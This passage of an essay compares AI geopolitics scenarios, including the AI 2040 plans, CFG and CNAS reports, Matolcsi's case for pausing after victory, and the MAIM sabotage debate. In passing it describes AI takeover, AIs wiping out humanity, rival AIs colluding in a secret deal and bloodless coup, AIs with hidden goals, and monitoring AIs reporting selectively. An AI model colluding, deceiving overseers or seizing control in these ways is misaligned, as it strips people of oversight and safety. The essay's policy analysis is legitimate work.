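| Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable lead and time to entrench it |
| Bounded | Easy | Racing | Little, unless American systems spread abroad first |
| Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Innovations that others copy freely, as with many earlier technologies |

The unipolar moment is the most attractive of the worlds with superintelligence. The United States could slow down for safety without losing its position, give allies secure access to its AI, and try to earn other countries' trust. Sullivan and Feldman compare this task to the one Washington faced in 1945 and think it would be much harder today, because other governments would wonder whether America was leading responsibly or serving its own interests.

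But they also expect China to start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence. The unipolar moment might then end once America had won, so the difficulty of catching up matters more than what China was doing beforehand. Catching up looks fairly easy at present, with Chinese models only months behind. If that stays true, the first country to reach superintelligence would have little time to use its lead. An intelligence explosion could still widen the gap, as could an advantage in chips and data centres that China can't match.

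It is less clear whether China is racing. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim for Chinese AI developers that it is in Silicon Valley. CNAS calls the Chinese approach messy and still developing, and says AGI might never become its main goal.

CNAS also questions whether a country that builds AGI first could turn it into wealth, power and influence, a step that the scenario sets tend to pass over quickly. The country can do so only if the AI can do specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. AGI could change the balance of power through economic growth, influence over information, new weapons, loss of control or its effects on politics. CNAS describes limits to each of these, and thinks that attempts to turn AGI into power could sometimes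 fail.

In the CNAS account, sole possession of AGI is the third of four phases. The United States and China both pursue AGI, one comes close, one has it alone, and then both have it. The phases could blur because it may be impossible to tell when AGI has arrived. CNAS also advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. If that plan is realistic for the United States, it is presumably realistic for China too.

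Sullivan and Feldman treat loss of control as a danger to manage, especially in the worlds with superintelligence. It isn't one of their three questions, but they say that if superintelligence came within reach, they might add a question about whether it is beneficial or dangerous. Barnett and Scher put that question first, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would leave no American lead to manage. A reader who agrees with them would have to split each of the top four rows of the table in two, and the United States would have won nothing in half of the resulting worlds.

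### Europe, China and everyone else

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, pays more attention to the countries that don't win. *The future of AI*, which it published in July 2025, contains five scenarios with two endings each. In Plateau, AI progress runs into technical limits; in Big AI, a few companies dominate; in Diplomacy, governments cooperate after a serious incident; in Arms race, the United States and China compete for military superiority; and in Take-off, AI improves itself very rapidly. The United States leads most clearly in Big AI, through its companies, and in Arms race, where its government works with them.

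In the Big AI scenario, nobody has superintelligence. Agents from five American companies handle projects that take several hours, but the agents still need human guidance. By early 2027, export controls have left Chinese companies more than a year behind. China invests heavily in catching up but doesn't start a full arms race, because the agents aren't militarily decisive. Europe wants its own AI, but its governments argue over where to put the data centres.

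The two endings of Big AI differ mainly in whether Europe has an alternative to American AI. In The agent economy, Washington effectively bans the open release of very large models, and the EU responds by requiring that publicly funded ones be open. A European company then trains a model good enough to compete and finds customers among governments and people who care about privacy. One American company carries out its threat to leave the EU, and the other four stay.

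In Silicon blackmail, the American rules also apply abroad. No cloud provider may host the training of a large open model, and the US government threatens tighter chip controls to enforce this. The EU retaliates by enforcing its own digital laws more strictly. Two American companies suspend their European operations, and the other three hint that they might follow unless the EU weakens its rules. The European Commission refuses. Within weeks, American companies begin pausing services across the EU, which struggles to keep essential digital systems running. Meanwhile, American economic growth rises by about a percentage point.

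The companies use their position for their own purposes, so this is not simply a victory for the United States. They are rumoured to have informally divided the world market among themselves. Other countries can't easily catch up even if they invest heavily, because the American companies also own the cloud services, phone systems and office software that make agents useful. CFG presents the ending as a case in which even governments can't challenge a handful of firms. American leadership in AI could thus leave Washington with less power over other countries than the companies have. Neither Aschenbrenner's nor Amodei's plan includes this possibility as an end state.

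The Arms race scenario describes how an American lead could cause a war before anyone wins. The United States sets up a secret project with its three leading AI companies. China steals several models from one of the companies and catches up by June 2027, then falls behind again because it has weaker infrastructure and less practical know-how. In February 2028, an American cyberattack sets the Chinese effort back by a month. China's president fears that the United States will have superhuman AI before 2029, and perhaps the means to destroy nuclear weapons before anyone can launch them. He publicly offers a pause in military AI development and links it to China's actions over Taiwan. Washington refuses because it could not check China's compliance. In one ending, Chinese troops land in Taiwan a month later, and in the other, the race ends in a fragile balance between rival blocs.

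Europe suffers from the race even though nobody is targeting it. The United States reduces its support for Ukraine to concentrate on China, and Russia gains territory. Washington gives the EU no warning before blocking European companies from selling chipmaking tools to China. When the Commission's president publicly hints at the secret American project, the United States threatens to withdraw its AI products. European leaders soften their statements because they need those products and the remaining American support for Ukraine.

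Smaller states do best in Licensed utopia, an ending of Diplomacy in which no country wins. The United States, the EU, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty that requires companies to get a licence for advanced AI. The companies pay a 25 per cent AI tax, which the treaty countries share according to population and development needs. The licensed companies are still few and powerful, and countries outside the treaty are shut out. But a formula sets each member's share, whereas in The New '90s Washington decides what other countries get.

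### How the sets were made

CFG started from nine yes-or-no factors, such as whether AI can automate AI research and whether the American lead over China is shorter than a year, which can combine in 512 ways. The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and revised the scenarios with help from 20 experts. The team first assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but added the ending with rival blocs after the experts objected.

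CFG decided early on not to treat decisive strategic advantage as a separate factor, because it thought superintelligence would probably bring one. Its scenarios therefore can't show whether a country that wins the technological race, such as the United States, would also come to dominate the others, a link that CNAS doubts.

None of the groups puts a number on the chance of an American victory. CFG considered giving probabilities but decided against it so that readers would take every scenario seriously. Pavel and colleagues chose high-impact outcomes over probable ones. They asked their interviewees which outcome was most likely but published no count of the answers. Sullivan and Feldman want officials to choose the world they find most likely, prepare a plan for each of the eight and update the odds as evidence comes in, but they give no starting odds. Barnett and Scher think the US government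 is likely to try something like a national project and that the project is unlikely to achieve its goals, but they rate only the dangers within each scenario. Two of RAND's eight scenarios favour the United States, but that share is not an estimate of the chance of an American victory.

Every set includes an American lead, but that also means little. Barnett and Scher built their national project from the writings of Aschenbrenner and Amodei. Pavel and colleagues cite Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo. CFG consulted Kokotajlo and Jeff Alstott of RAND, whom Pavel and colleagues thank for his support. Because these people have read and advised one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate investigations would be.

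None of the sets follows an American-led order for long. Both endings of Big AI stop in late 2028, less than two years after the American companies pull clearly ahead. RAND's scenarios and those in *Foreign Affairs* are undated sketches of a few paragraphs each. *AI 2027* gives more detail about life under American rule than any of them, though it reaches only about 2030. Sullivan and Feldman warn that the unipolar moment might not be permanent, and leave Washington to decide what to do when other countries start to catch up.

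## The AI 2040 plans that end in war, and the proposal to pause after victory

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a sequel to *AI 2027* in which the United States tries to win only under plans the group advises against. *AI 2040* opens by recalling that the earlier scenario predicted "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". The second outcome must refer to the slowdown ending, in which an American committee controls a world government by 2030. *AI 2027* had presented that ending as the more hopeful of its two in April 2025, but by the time of the sequel the group counted it among the outcomes to avoid.

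The AI Futures Project calls its preferred course Plan A "because it's a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American president has to choose a plan in 2029, when AI is about a year away from automating its own research. Under Plan A, the president proposes that the United States and China both slow down, and China agrees. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), companies declare their large purchases of chips, each country sends inspectors into the other's data centres, and all new training stops until each side can verify what the other is doing. Research then resumes in public. AI matches the best human experts in 2035, stays at that level for five years, and moves on towards superintelligence in 2040.

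To discourage cheating, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival country could easily seize or destroy them. Nobody wins under Plan A, but the United States still gets 35 per cent of the world's computing power and robots, compared with 20 per cent for China and 45 per cent for everyone else.

### Sabotage, a short pause or a race

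Plan B closely resembles Aschenbrenner's Project. The president merges the staff, chips and algorithms of the major American companies into one project and has ultimate control over it. Countries that join an American-led coalition get access to the best AI and a share of its benefits, while those that stay out "will become our adversaries". Other governments ask how they can check that the United States is following its own rules, but they get no satisfying answer because it won't let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

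The United States then sabotages the Chinese programme to gain time for safety research. The conflict escalates from cyberattacks to physical sabotage, and each country fears that the other will reach superintelligence first. By 2031, the president has two bad options: hand control to the AIs or escalate towards war. *AI 2040* doesn't describe what would happen after a handover.

According to Hamamoto, the group has "complicated feelings" about Plan B. If the government carried it out well, it might gain more time than a pause by the leading company. But a government could easily keep the sabotage and drop the slowdown, so that it was racing and fighting at once. There may also be a safer way to slow China. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of his July interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then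 invite China to do the same. Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the American companies would slow the Chinese ones too.

In Plan C, the leading American company uses some of its lead for safety, and nobody sabotages China. The president first spends a year seeking an agreement. Britain, France, India, Australia, Japan and South Korea push for one that would prevent an intelligence explosion and let countries like them build their own advanced AI. The talks fail because China insists on inspecting American data centres and the United States refuses.

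The leading company then reluctantly pauses, just before AI can fully automate its research. Its competitors catch up and China gets closer. The companies tell the president that they can spend 20 per cent of their computing power on safety and still move comfortably faster than China, so the intelligence explosion goes ahead. *AI 2040* refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* for the rest of the story.

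Plan D is a race at nearly full speed, with light regulation and at least 1 per cent of resources going to safety. Private companies stay in charge, and America's China policy is simply to get to superintelligence first. AI automates coding in early 2030 and makes AI research five times faster than today. By late 2030, AI outperforms the top human experts and makes AI research 250 times faster. Superintelligence arrives in early 2031. The group thinks the situation would by then closely resemble *AI 2027*, so it refers readers to that scenario's race ending, in which the AIs wipe out humanity.

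The group calls Plan D "atrocious", and loss of control is only one of its reasons. Even if the superintelligence obeyed, some chief executive or president would have a tempting chance to become a dictator. China, Russia, India, Europe and Brazil would eventually realise that the United States was about to run an intelligence explosion. They would have reason to fear economic and military domination, and one of them might start a world war to prevent it.

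### The group's odds

Eli Lifland, one of the six people who wrote *AI 2040*, compares the plans in a supplement. He adds a variant called C+, in which American regulation slows the companies by at least two months without any sabotage of China. His estimates assume that the United States attempts each plan from early 2029. Takeoff here means the time between AI that automates coding and AI that could take over the world. The last column shows the range of probabilities that five of the six writers gave for each plan happening.

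| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance of the plan happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: short pause by the leader | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

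Based on these numbers, sabotage looks like a poor choice. Cyberattacks on China extend takeoff by only about six months more than domestic regulation does. Physical attacks add another year but carry a much higher risk of war. Yet Plan B has the same chance of a great future as C+.

The estimates also suggest that controlling the AI is only about half the problem. Assuming a great future requires avoiding an AI takeover, only half of the futures without a takeover turn out great in Plans B and C, and 40 per cent do in Plan D. The rest presumably include wars, dictatorships and other disappointing outcomes in which the AI followed someone's instructions.

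Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, and his colleagues' estimates differ widely. For Plan C, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 70 per cent, while Ryan Greenblatt puts it at about 20. The comparison also favours the plan that the group has worked on most. Larsen (2026) says in a follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, that nobody has publicly worked through a competing proposal in nearly as much depth. Plan A has a whole set of supplements explaining how it succeeds, so it easily looks better than sabotage, which gets a short chapter.

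Plan A could fail too. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the group's own estimate of a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. That is a fair criticism of Plan A as a forecast, but all five people who gave odds think Plan D is the most likely plan, so the group is claiming only that Plan A would be better, not that it will happen.

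### The bloodless ending, a year later

The group's story for Plan B ends with a choice between war and handing power to the AIs. Plan C has no new ending, and in the old one American and Chinese AIs together arrange the bloodless coup in China. *Pause, at least after unipolarity* (2026), by David Matolcsi, who works at the European AI Office but writes in a personal capacity, is therefore only partly right that both stories end in a war between the United States and China. Matolcsi does expect that in Plan B a handover without a treaty would lead to war anyway, either between the countries or between the AIs that had taken them over.

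Matolcsi acknowledges in a footnote that he counts this coup as a kind of war. He expects a real version of Plan C to end in a more obvious war, without the elaborate trickery of the 2025 story. That is plausible, but it is his own forecast, and the AI Futures Project has not replaced its bloodless ending with a war.

It does give reasons to think less of the plan that leads there. Hamamoto reports that the group doesn't think a slowdown of a few months would be enough, because it expects the safety teams to be understaffed, hurried and overconfident. In the 2025 story, a slowdown of about that length was enough. The group's warning about a world war under Plan D also applies, because a pause of a few months would not make an American intelligence explosion much less alarming to other countries.

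Matolcsi also reports that the group gives Plans B and C a combined chance of 40 per cent, and Plan D another 30 per cent. The first figure is correct only if it includes Plan C+, because the highest estimates for B and C alone add up to only 35 per cent. The figure for Plan D is the median of the five estimates, which are 25, 28, 30, 30 and 50 per cent. On these figures, there is about a 70 per cent chance that the United States tries in some way to stay ahead of China through the intelligence explosion.

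### Why stop after winning?

Matolcsi thinks military unipolarity will probably arrive within our lifetime, whichever plan governments choose. The alternative, he argues, is a cold war that never ends. Hostile powers would keep building better AIs and more terrible weapons, and would eventually take their rivalry into space. For this to continue, no country could ever gain a decisive lead, or every country that did would have to decline to use it. He doesn't call this impossible, but he thinks that over 50 years of very fast technological change, some country will gain such a lead and use it.

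It could break down in several ways. One country might win a war and disarm the others. A coalition formed under Plan A might offer everyone a deal and use force against any nuclear power that refused it. Or misaligned AIs might take over. Matolcsi expects a worldwide monopoly on military force, a stronger position than the United States held in the 1990s. He hopes whoever held it would leave other countries alone except on military matters and the building of more powerful AI.

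Matolcsi then asks why the winner would go on to build superintelligence. The usual reason for hurrying is that a rival might build it first. Once the winner can prevent that, this reason no longer applies, and he wants AI development to stop for a long time.

He argues that keeping the peace takes much less capable AI than people assume. He borrows Amodei's image of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning a very large number of AIs that are each about as clever as a brilliant person. Such a workforce could probably design bee-sized drones that cut the wires of every nuclear missile at once, and could watch for anyone secretly building weapons or superintelligence. (He offers no evidence for the drones, which are as speculative as Aschenbrenner's mouse-sized ones.)

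The AIs would also need less wisdom. Matolcsi says there are people he would trust to keep the peace if someone made a billion copies of them, because the job has simple rules: stop wars, stop anyone from building smarter AI, and otherwise stay out of politics. Building a superintelligence is much harder. Each generation of AIs would have to design a trustworthy successor, even as their understanding of the world changed in ways no human could follow. They might also become so persuasive that the idea of them giving people impartial advice would no longer mean anything.

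He admits that even the peacekeepers would need to be very reliably aligned. An AI that can defeat a nuclear power will understand its own situation well, and its owners would have to give it wide access to monitor every country. If several powers shared control, the AIs would also have to be strong enough that none of those powers could switch them off, so humans could no longer beat them in a fight.

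One commenter objected that once people have handed that much power to AIs, their fate is already settled. Either people aligned the AIs well enough to trust them with the next step, including a decision not to take it, or people have lost control. Matolcsi replied by imagining AIs about as thoughtful and benevolent as the average researcher at an AI company. He would expect an army of them, with some checks and balances, to keep its oath to human democracy, but he would be far more frightened to let them decide whether it was safe to build something smarter.

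Matolcsi is right that these are different jobs. Many people could be honest police officers without knowing how to write a constitution for a species smarter than they are. But his distinction helps only if the AIs are at least as trustworthy as his average researcher. If they have hidden goals, a pause would leave them in charge of the world's weapons for a century.

### Winning before superintelligence

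The proposal also depends on winning with AI that is not yet superintelligent. Matolcsi hopes that if there must be a war, the winner will fight it with the least superintelligent AIs that can win with acceptable losses. The group's own scenarios leave little time for this. In Plan D, only a few months pass between AI that outperforms the top experts and superintelligence. The winner would have to defeat China in those months and then pause AI development, just after learning how much a more capable model might have helped in the war. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the United States already has a superintelligence three months before the treaty with China.

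A pause after victory therefore fits a slow takeoff much better than a fast one. Plan B allows two or three years, which might be enough. Plan A allows even more time and includes its own version of the pause, halting AI at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the group doesn't want that halt to last much longer. Agreements tend to collapse, as the American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons did when they expired in 2026. About 1.5 per cent of the world's AI chips might escape the inspectors, and a secret project could use them to gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, people will also be able to train dangerous AI on ordinary university computers, which no inspector could track.

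A single military power would solve some of these problems, because it wouldn't need its rivals to keep an agreement and could shut down any secret project it found. But the compute needed to train a given model would keep falling, so the pause would become harder to enforce the longer it lasted. In Plan S, the group's scenario for an indefinite global shutdown, a ban and a strong taboo make AI research at least ten times slower. Aschenbrenner used a trend of half an order of magnitude a year for gains in algorithmic efficiency. If the ban slowed that trend exactly tenfold, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train at the start of the pause would take one chip a century later, even if chips never improved.

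By then, the peacekeepers would have to watch almost every computer in the world. Matolcsi accepts the need for AI surveillance and hopes it can protect privacy. Over a decade, this surveillance might mean inspecting a few thousand data centres, but over a century it would become much closer to the surveillance state that Amodei and Aschenbrenner fear. The monitoring AIs might, however, report only what they were looking for.

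Alexander nonetheless nearly agrees with Matolcsi. He writes that going too slowly is much less dangerous once trustworthy AIs control the nuclear weapons, and that if the AIs say they need until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence is safe, people should wait. The story moves on soon after 2040 only for narrative flow. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A also lets the pause continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. Alexander and Matolcsi still disagree, mostly about who decides when the pause ends. Alexander would rely heavily on the AIs' advice, while Matolcsi worries that the AIs would repeat the prejudices of their makers, who have spent their careers making AI more powerful.

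### Russell's three outcomes

Bertrand Russell made a similar argument in 1951. He predicted that by the end of the century, unless something quite unforeseen happened, humanity would be extinct, have collapsed into barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or live under a single world government with a monopoly on the major weapons. None of these happened. A commenter asked Matolcsi why his prediction should be any more accurate, and mentioned the AI researcher Richard Ngo's suspicion that unipolarity seems natural partly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine.

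Matolcsi replied that Russell's prediction wasn't that bad. He thought there had been about a 50 per cent chance of a nuclear war or something like a world government by 2000. In his view, Russell went wrong mainly because he expected technology to keep speeding up, but progress slowed. In 2000 the hydrogen bomb was still the most powerful weapon, nobody could reliably shoot down long-range missiles, and leaders on both sides had accepted that they could not win a nuclear war. Matolcsi expects AI to end this stagnation and make Russell's prediction come true.

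The commenter wasn't convinced. Russell had expected war as soon as the Soviet Union had enough atomic bombs, whether or not technology improved further. The commenter thought that peace had lasted because nuclear weapons are much easier to use than to stop, and because of agreements of a kind Russell hadn't expected, such as the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

The early Cold War supports the commenter. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, and American submarines with nuclear missiles went on patrol in 1960. Military technology was changing about as fast as Russell had feared, yet neither a nuclear war nor a world government followed. A slowdown that most people date to the 1970s can't explain why. The new weapons made it harder to destroy an enemy's forces before it could retaliate, since nobody could be sure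 of finding the submarines.

So Matolcsi's argument depends on AI making it easier to disarm a nuclear power, not just speeding up technology. The last major surge in weapons research made this harder. The drones he describes would make it easier if they worked, but AI could also help the weaker side hide its missiles and protect its wires.

Matolcsi also pointed out that the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 sovereign states in 1648, and that only about seven now cover the same territory, almost all of them in the EU or NATO. This shows that states can merge, but these have not merged into one, and the number of independent countries in the world has risen steeply since 1945. A third commenter thought Russell would have been right if he had predicted unipolarity instead of a world government, because the United States had no serious rival in 2000. Matolcsi replied that even in 2000 the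 United States could not easily have forced a nuclear-armed China to stop building AI, and that the world was much less unipolar 26 years later.

### Ending a pause of a hundred years

Matolcsi worries that a world under one military power might stagnate, and that people would never decide to go further. He therefore suggests setting deadlines in advance. The next increase in AI's abilities would come after 100 years, and the first ship to colonise another star system would leave after 200. Both would happen unless 80 per cent of the population voted against them.

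He thinks the work in between would take several generations. Children would grow up in a richer society and become somewhat wiser than their parents. After a generation or two, people might start using moderate genetic engineering, and some of their descendants might later merge with machines. Those later generations would decide what to do about superintelligence. He told a commenter that if they never felt ready, maybe they shouldn't build it.

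The proposal to pause after victory is a response to people who think the five-year halt in Plan A is enough. One of them argued that five years of study at the level of top human experts could show that the AIs were following instructions and not plotting, and that harder problems, such as an AI whose concepts no human can grasp, might not become easier with more time. Matolcsi replied that five to ten years is about two election cycles, and that scientists might convince themselves in that time, but most people could not understand what was about to happen, let alone consent to it.

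Another commenter thought permanent stagnation was likely if the dominant party cared more about keeping power than about improving the world, and expected today's political leaders and AI executives to have those priorities. This commenter would rather trust a thoughtful AI to govern during a long period of reflection. The deadlines help against a society that has simply grown comfortable, because it would need an 80 per cent vote to stay as it was. They don't solve the problem of a regime intent on keeping power, because one that can stop everyone else from building superintelligence can also ignore a rule its founders wrote a century earlier, or make sure it wins that vote.

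Matolcsi knowingly accepts the risk that the pause never ends, because he thinks it is less dangerous than rushing to build minds that nobody can understand or correct. Whether he is right depends partly on who wins. Under a decent government, people could live well in a permanent pause, with cheap goods, good medicine and no great wars. Under a dictatorship with perfect surveillance, the pause would protect the regime by preventing further AI development, the only thing that might have ended it.

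### Pausing now

The simplest objection in the comments was that people should ask for a pause today. This would be easier to explain than a pause after world domination, sound less strange, and be much safer. It would require a bigger sacrifice from the United States, which would have to give up a lead it could still use, but it would also make clear that superintelligence threatens everyone. Matolcsi agreed that sooner is better. He presents his proposal as a backup in case no pause happens before one side can overpower the rest.

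A backup is worth having, since the AI Futures Project thinks some form of race is much more likely than a deal. But a promise to stop after winning could make racing look more responsible than it is. Aschenbrenner and Amodei already argue that the United States should get ahead first and be careful later. Nate Soares of MIRI sees a better chance of stopping before anyone wins. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as doubting that Plan A would work as written but thinking it might produce evidence that persuaded world leaders to switch to Plan S. A government that had just won a war using its AIs would probably be harder to persuade, because the AIs would have been loyal during the war.

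The strongest part of Matolcsi's argument doesn't depend on his prediction that unipolarity is coming. If a country has truly won, it can no longer cite its rivals as a reason to hurry, and anyone who still wants to build superintelligence has to defend it on its merits. There would still be plenty of other motives to build it. Matolcsi expects the people in charge to be rich, popular and used to making AI more powerful, and he expects their AIs to encourage them to continue.

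## Whether a lead in AI could be made to last

In 2024 the essayist Gwern Branwen challenged supporters of an AI race to explain how they would keep their lead after winning. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* supposes that the United States reaches AGI a year before China, or two at the most. In this scenario, Xi Jinping realises he has badly misjudged the situation, declares a national emergency and sets out to have a Chinese AGI within a year. Branwen asks what the United States would do with its millions of AGIs in those twelve months to stop China from catching up.

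None of the options Branwen lists is attractive. The United States could hack Chinese AI programmes on a massive scale, but this would be an attack on a nuclear power and would work only while the hacking continued. It could ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland, but China has a veto in the Security Council. It could share or license its AI to appease Beijing, but that would give the lead away. Or it could accept a year of economic growth above 10 per cent before Chinese AGIs arrive. Branwen calls it unserious to hope that the AGIs would think of something better, because they may only be able to suggest options that the government has already refused.

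Branwen thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked themselves the same question once they knew that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb programme. Building the bomb guaranteed that other countries, above all the Soviet Union, would want one too. John von Neumann's proposal to attack the Soviet Union first could in theory have preserved the American monopoly, but the government was never going to carry it out. It tried diplomacy with the Baruch Plan, which failed, and the monopoly ended after four years.

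Unlike atomic bombs, AI could help to build its own successors, so an American lead might grow during Branwen's twelve months.

### How long a research lead lasts

Suppose again that ordinary researchers would need another five to ten years to reach the point where physical limits and diminishing returns stopped them. A country's research progress multiplier then determines how soon it gets there:

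| Research progress multiplier | Time for 5 years of research | Time for 10 years of research |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 183 days | 365 days |
| 25 | 73 days | 146 days |
| 100 | 18 days | 37 days |
| 150 | 12 days | 24 days |
| 200 | 9 days | 18 days |

If the United States had a multiplier of 100 and China had one of 10, and both started from the same point, the United States would reach the limits five to eleven months before China. If China also started two months late, the gap could be slightly more than a year. So even a tenfold advantage in research speed would give the United States a lead of only about a year. After that, more research would no longer keep it ahead, and it would have to rely on any weapons or factories it had built, or sabotage it had carried out, in the meantime.

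Under the multipliers in *AI 2027*, the lead would last less time than that. In August 2027 they are 25 for the United States and 10 for China, so the United States would reach the limits four to seven months before China. By February 2028, in the slowdown ending, they are 200 and 150, and the gap shrinks to between three and six days.

These figures depend heavily on how much research is left, and five to ten years could be far too little. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimate how long human researchers with a fixed supply of chips would take to get from an AI that is superhuman at coding to superintelligence. Their median guesses for the three stages are 4, 19 and 95 years. That adds up to 118 years, which would take 14 months at a constant multiplier of 100 and almost 12 years at 10. On those numbers, the American lead would last more than a decade. (The guesses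 are very uncertain. For the last stage, the 80 per cent range runs from 2.4 years to a million.)

But the multipliers are not expected to stay constant. Kokotajlo and Lifland have the multiplier rise from 5 at the first milestone to 25, 250 and finally 2,000, so the whole progression takes about a year. A Chinese project that followed the same path two months later would stay two months behind, but at a multiplier of 250, two months of research equal about 42 years at the ordinary pace. Automated research can therefore make the gap in ability enormous without making the lead last any longer, because the gap would close again once the leader ran out of things to discover.

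The example also leaves out computing power. In *AI 2027*, American companies have seven times as much of it as China. Even if both countries had found every useful algorithm, the Americans could train larger models and run seven times as many copies of them. That advantage would last until China could make or buy enough chips, and it is probably the best reason to expect a lead to last after the research is finished.

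Theft can shorten a lead. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese project owes much of its position to stealing a model called Agent-2. Afterwards, OpenBrain closes most of its fast internet connections, so that copying the next model, a file of about 10 terabytes, would take more than three months. The slower connections don't stop a spy from passing on that model's design and the plans for its successor, because such ideas can be short enough to say aloud. The government later catches him by wiretapping the staff.

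### What a leader could do with the time

People who expect the lead to last think the leader would turn it into something harder to copy. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no single superweapon matters as much as the ability to invent and deploy new ones faster than anyone else. Both work at the Center for AI Safety and want to deter attempts to gain such an advantage, so they aren't making this argument to promote a race.

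A lead in building a robot economy would last longer than a lead in research, because a follower can catch up in research by finding the same algorithms but has no similar way to catch up on factories. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, growth speeds up until the economy doubles every seven or eight months. At that rate, a one-year head start makes an economy about three times as large. If China then grew just as fast, its economy would stay a third the size of the American one for as long as the boom continued. But China already has the stronger manufacturing base, so the United States would spend part of its head start catching up.

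The new science also has to become equipment that soldiers can use. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have advanced by a century, and navies might be able to find the submarines that nuclear deterrence depends on. That revolution would take a decade, though. A country with an eleven-month lead would gain about nine years' worth of sensor research from its lead, and would still have to build the sensors and spread them through the oceans. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it, and compared the problem to serving a feast to someone whose jaw is wired shut.

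Sabotage could lengthen the lead. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks slow the Chinese project by 40 per cent. In the example above, the same reduction would delay a Chinese project with a multiplier of 10 by another four to eight months. To make the lead permanent, the United States would have to stop the project and every later one. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* avoids this only because of the secret deal between the two countries' AIs.

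Pruet and colleagues say that how fast advantages erode depends on how AI spreads, but they don't estimate the speed. They also consider it an open question whether a country with ten times its adversary's computing power would make discoveries decisively faster. They work for one of the companies best placed to know, and they ask AI companies to start measuring such things, so other people's confident claims that a lead would last deserve some suspicion.

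### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Rivals would have good reason to act before the leader finished any of this. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

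Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, reconstruct the opposing argument in four steps. Superintelligence would let its first owner dominate the world. China would rather risk a war than live under American domination. The United States would rather slow down than fight that war. Both countries therefore hold back, and the threat of sabotage keeps them from changing their minds. If this argument is right, a lead could not be made to last because rivals would stop any country from gaining one.

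Sabotage looks feasible. AI companies train their best models on billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to hide underground. Security at most companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage, tell each other which projects they would attack, and start with mild measures before moving to harsher ones. Inspections could later replace some spying.

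Wildeford and Delaney doubt that AI projects can deter each other as nuclear arsenals do. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so China would have to decide how much progress was too much. It might not be able to see what an American model could do. Destroyed data centres can be rebuilt, and training can move elsewhere. They also question the first step of the argument, because AI might improve gradually enough for China to stay close, China might steal the models, or it might protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate regardless of what the Americans had built.

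Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison with MAD is misleading. To retaliate under MAD, a country must know who attacked it and have weapons left, but MAIM requires neither because the country acts first, much as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme. They also propose a specific red line, an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs does AI research with no humans involved. They say that in most projections this would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to interfere.

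The threat of sabotage depends on the recursion being neither too slow nor too fast. If it takes years, rivals can keep up and have less need for sabotage. If it takes a few weeks, as it would if AI made research 100 times faster with ten years of work left at the old pace, rivals may not notice in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that inspections could support earlier red lines, but earlier stages of automation look much more like ordinary business. For example, American companies already have AI write most of their code, and no country has bombed them in response.

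Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a harder objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. A country loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat of attack or ignores the threat and is attacked, so it has little to lose by ignoring it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined country, because that country would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable answer, but it describes a way to delay a bid for dominance, not a stable peace. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a LessWrong post, goes further and argues that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. The post predicts that the uncertainty will lead to miscalculation.

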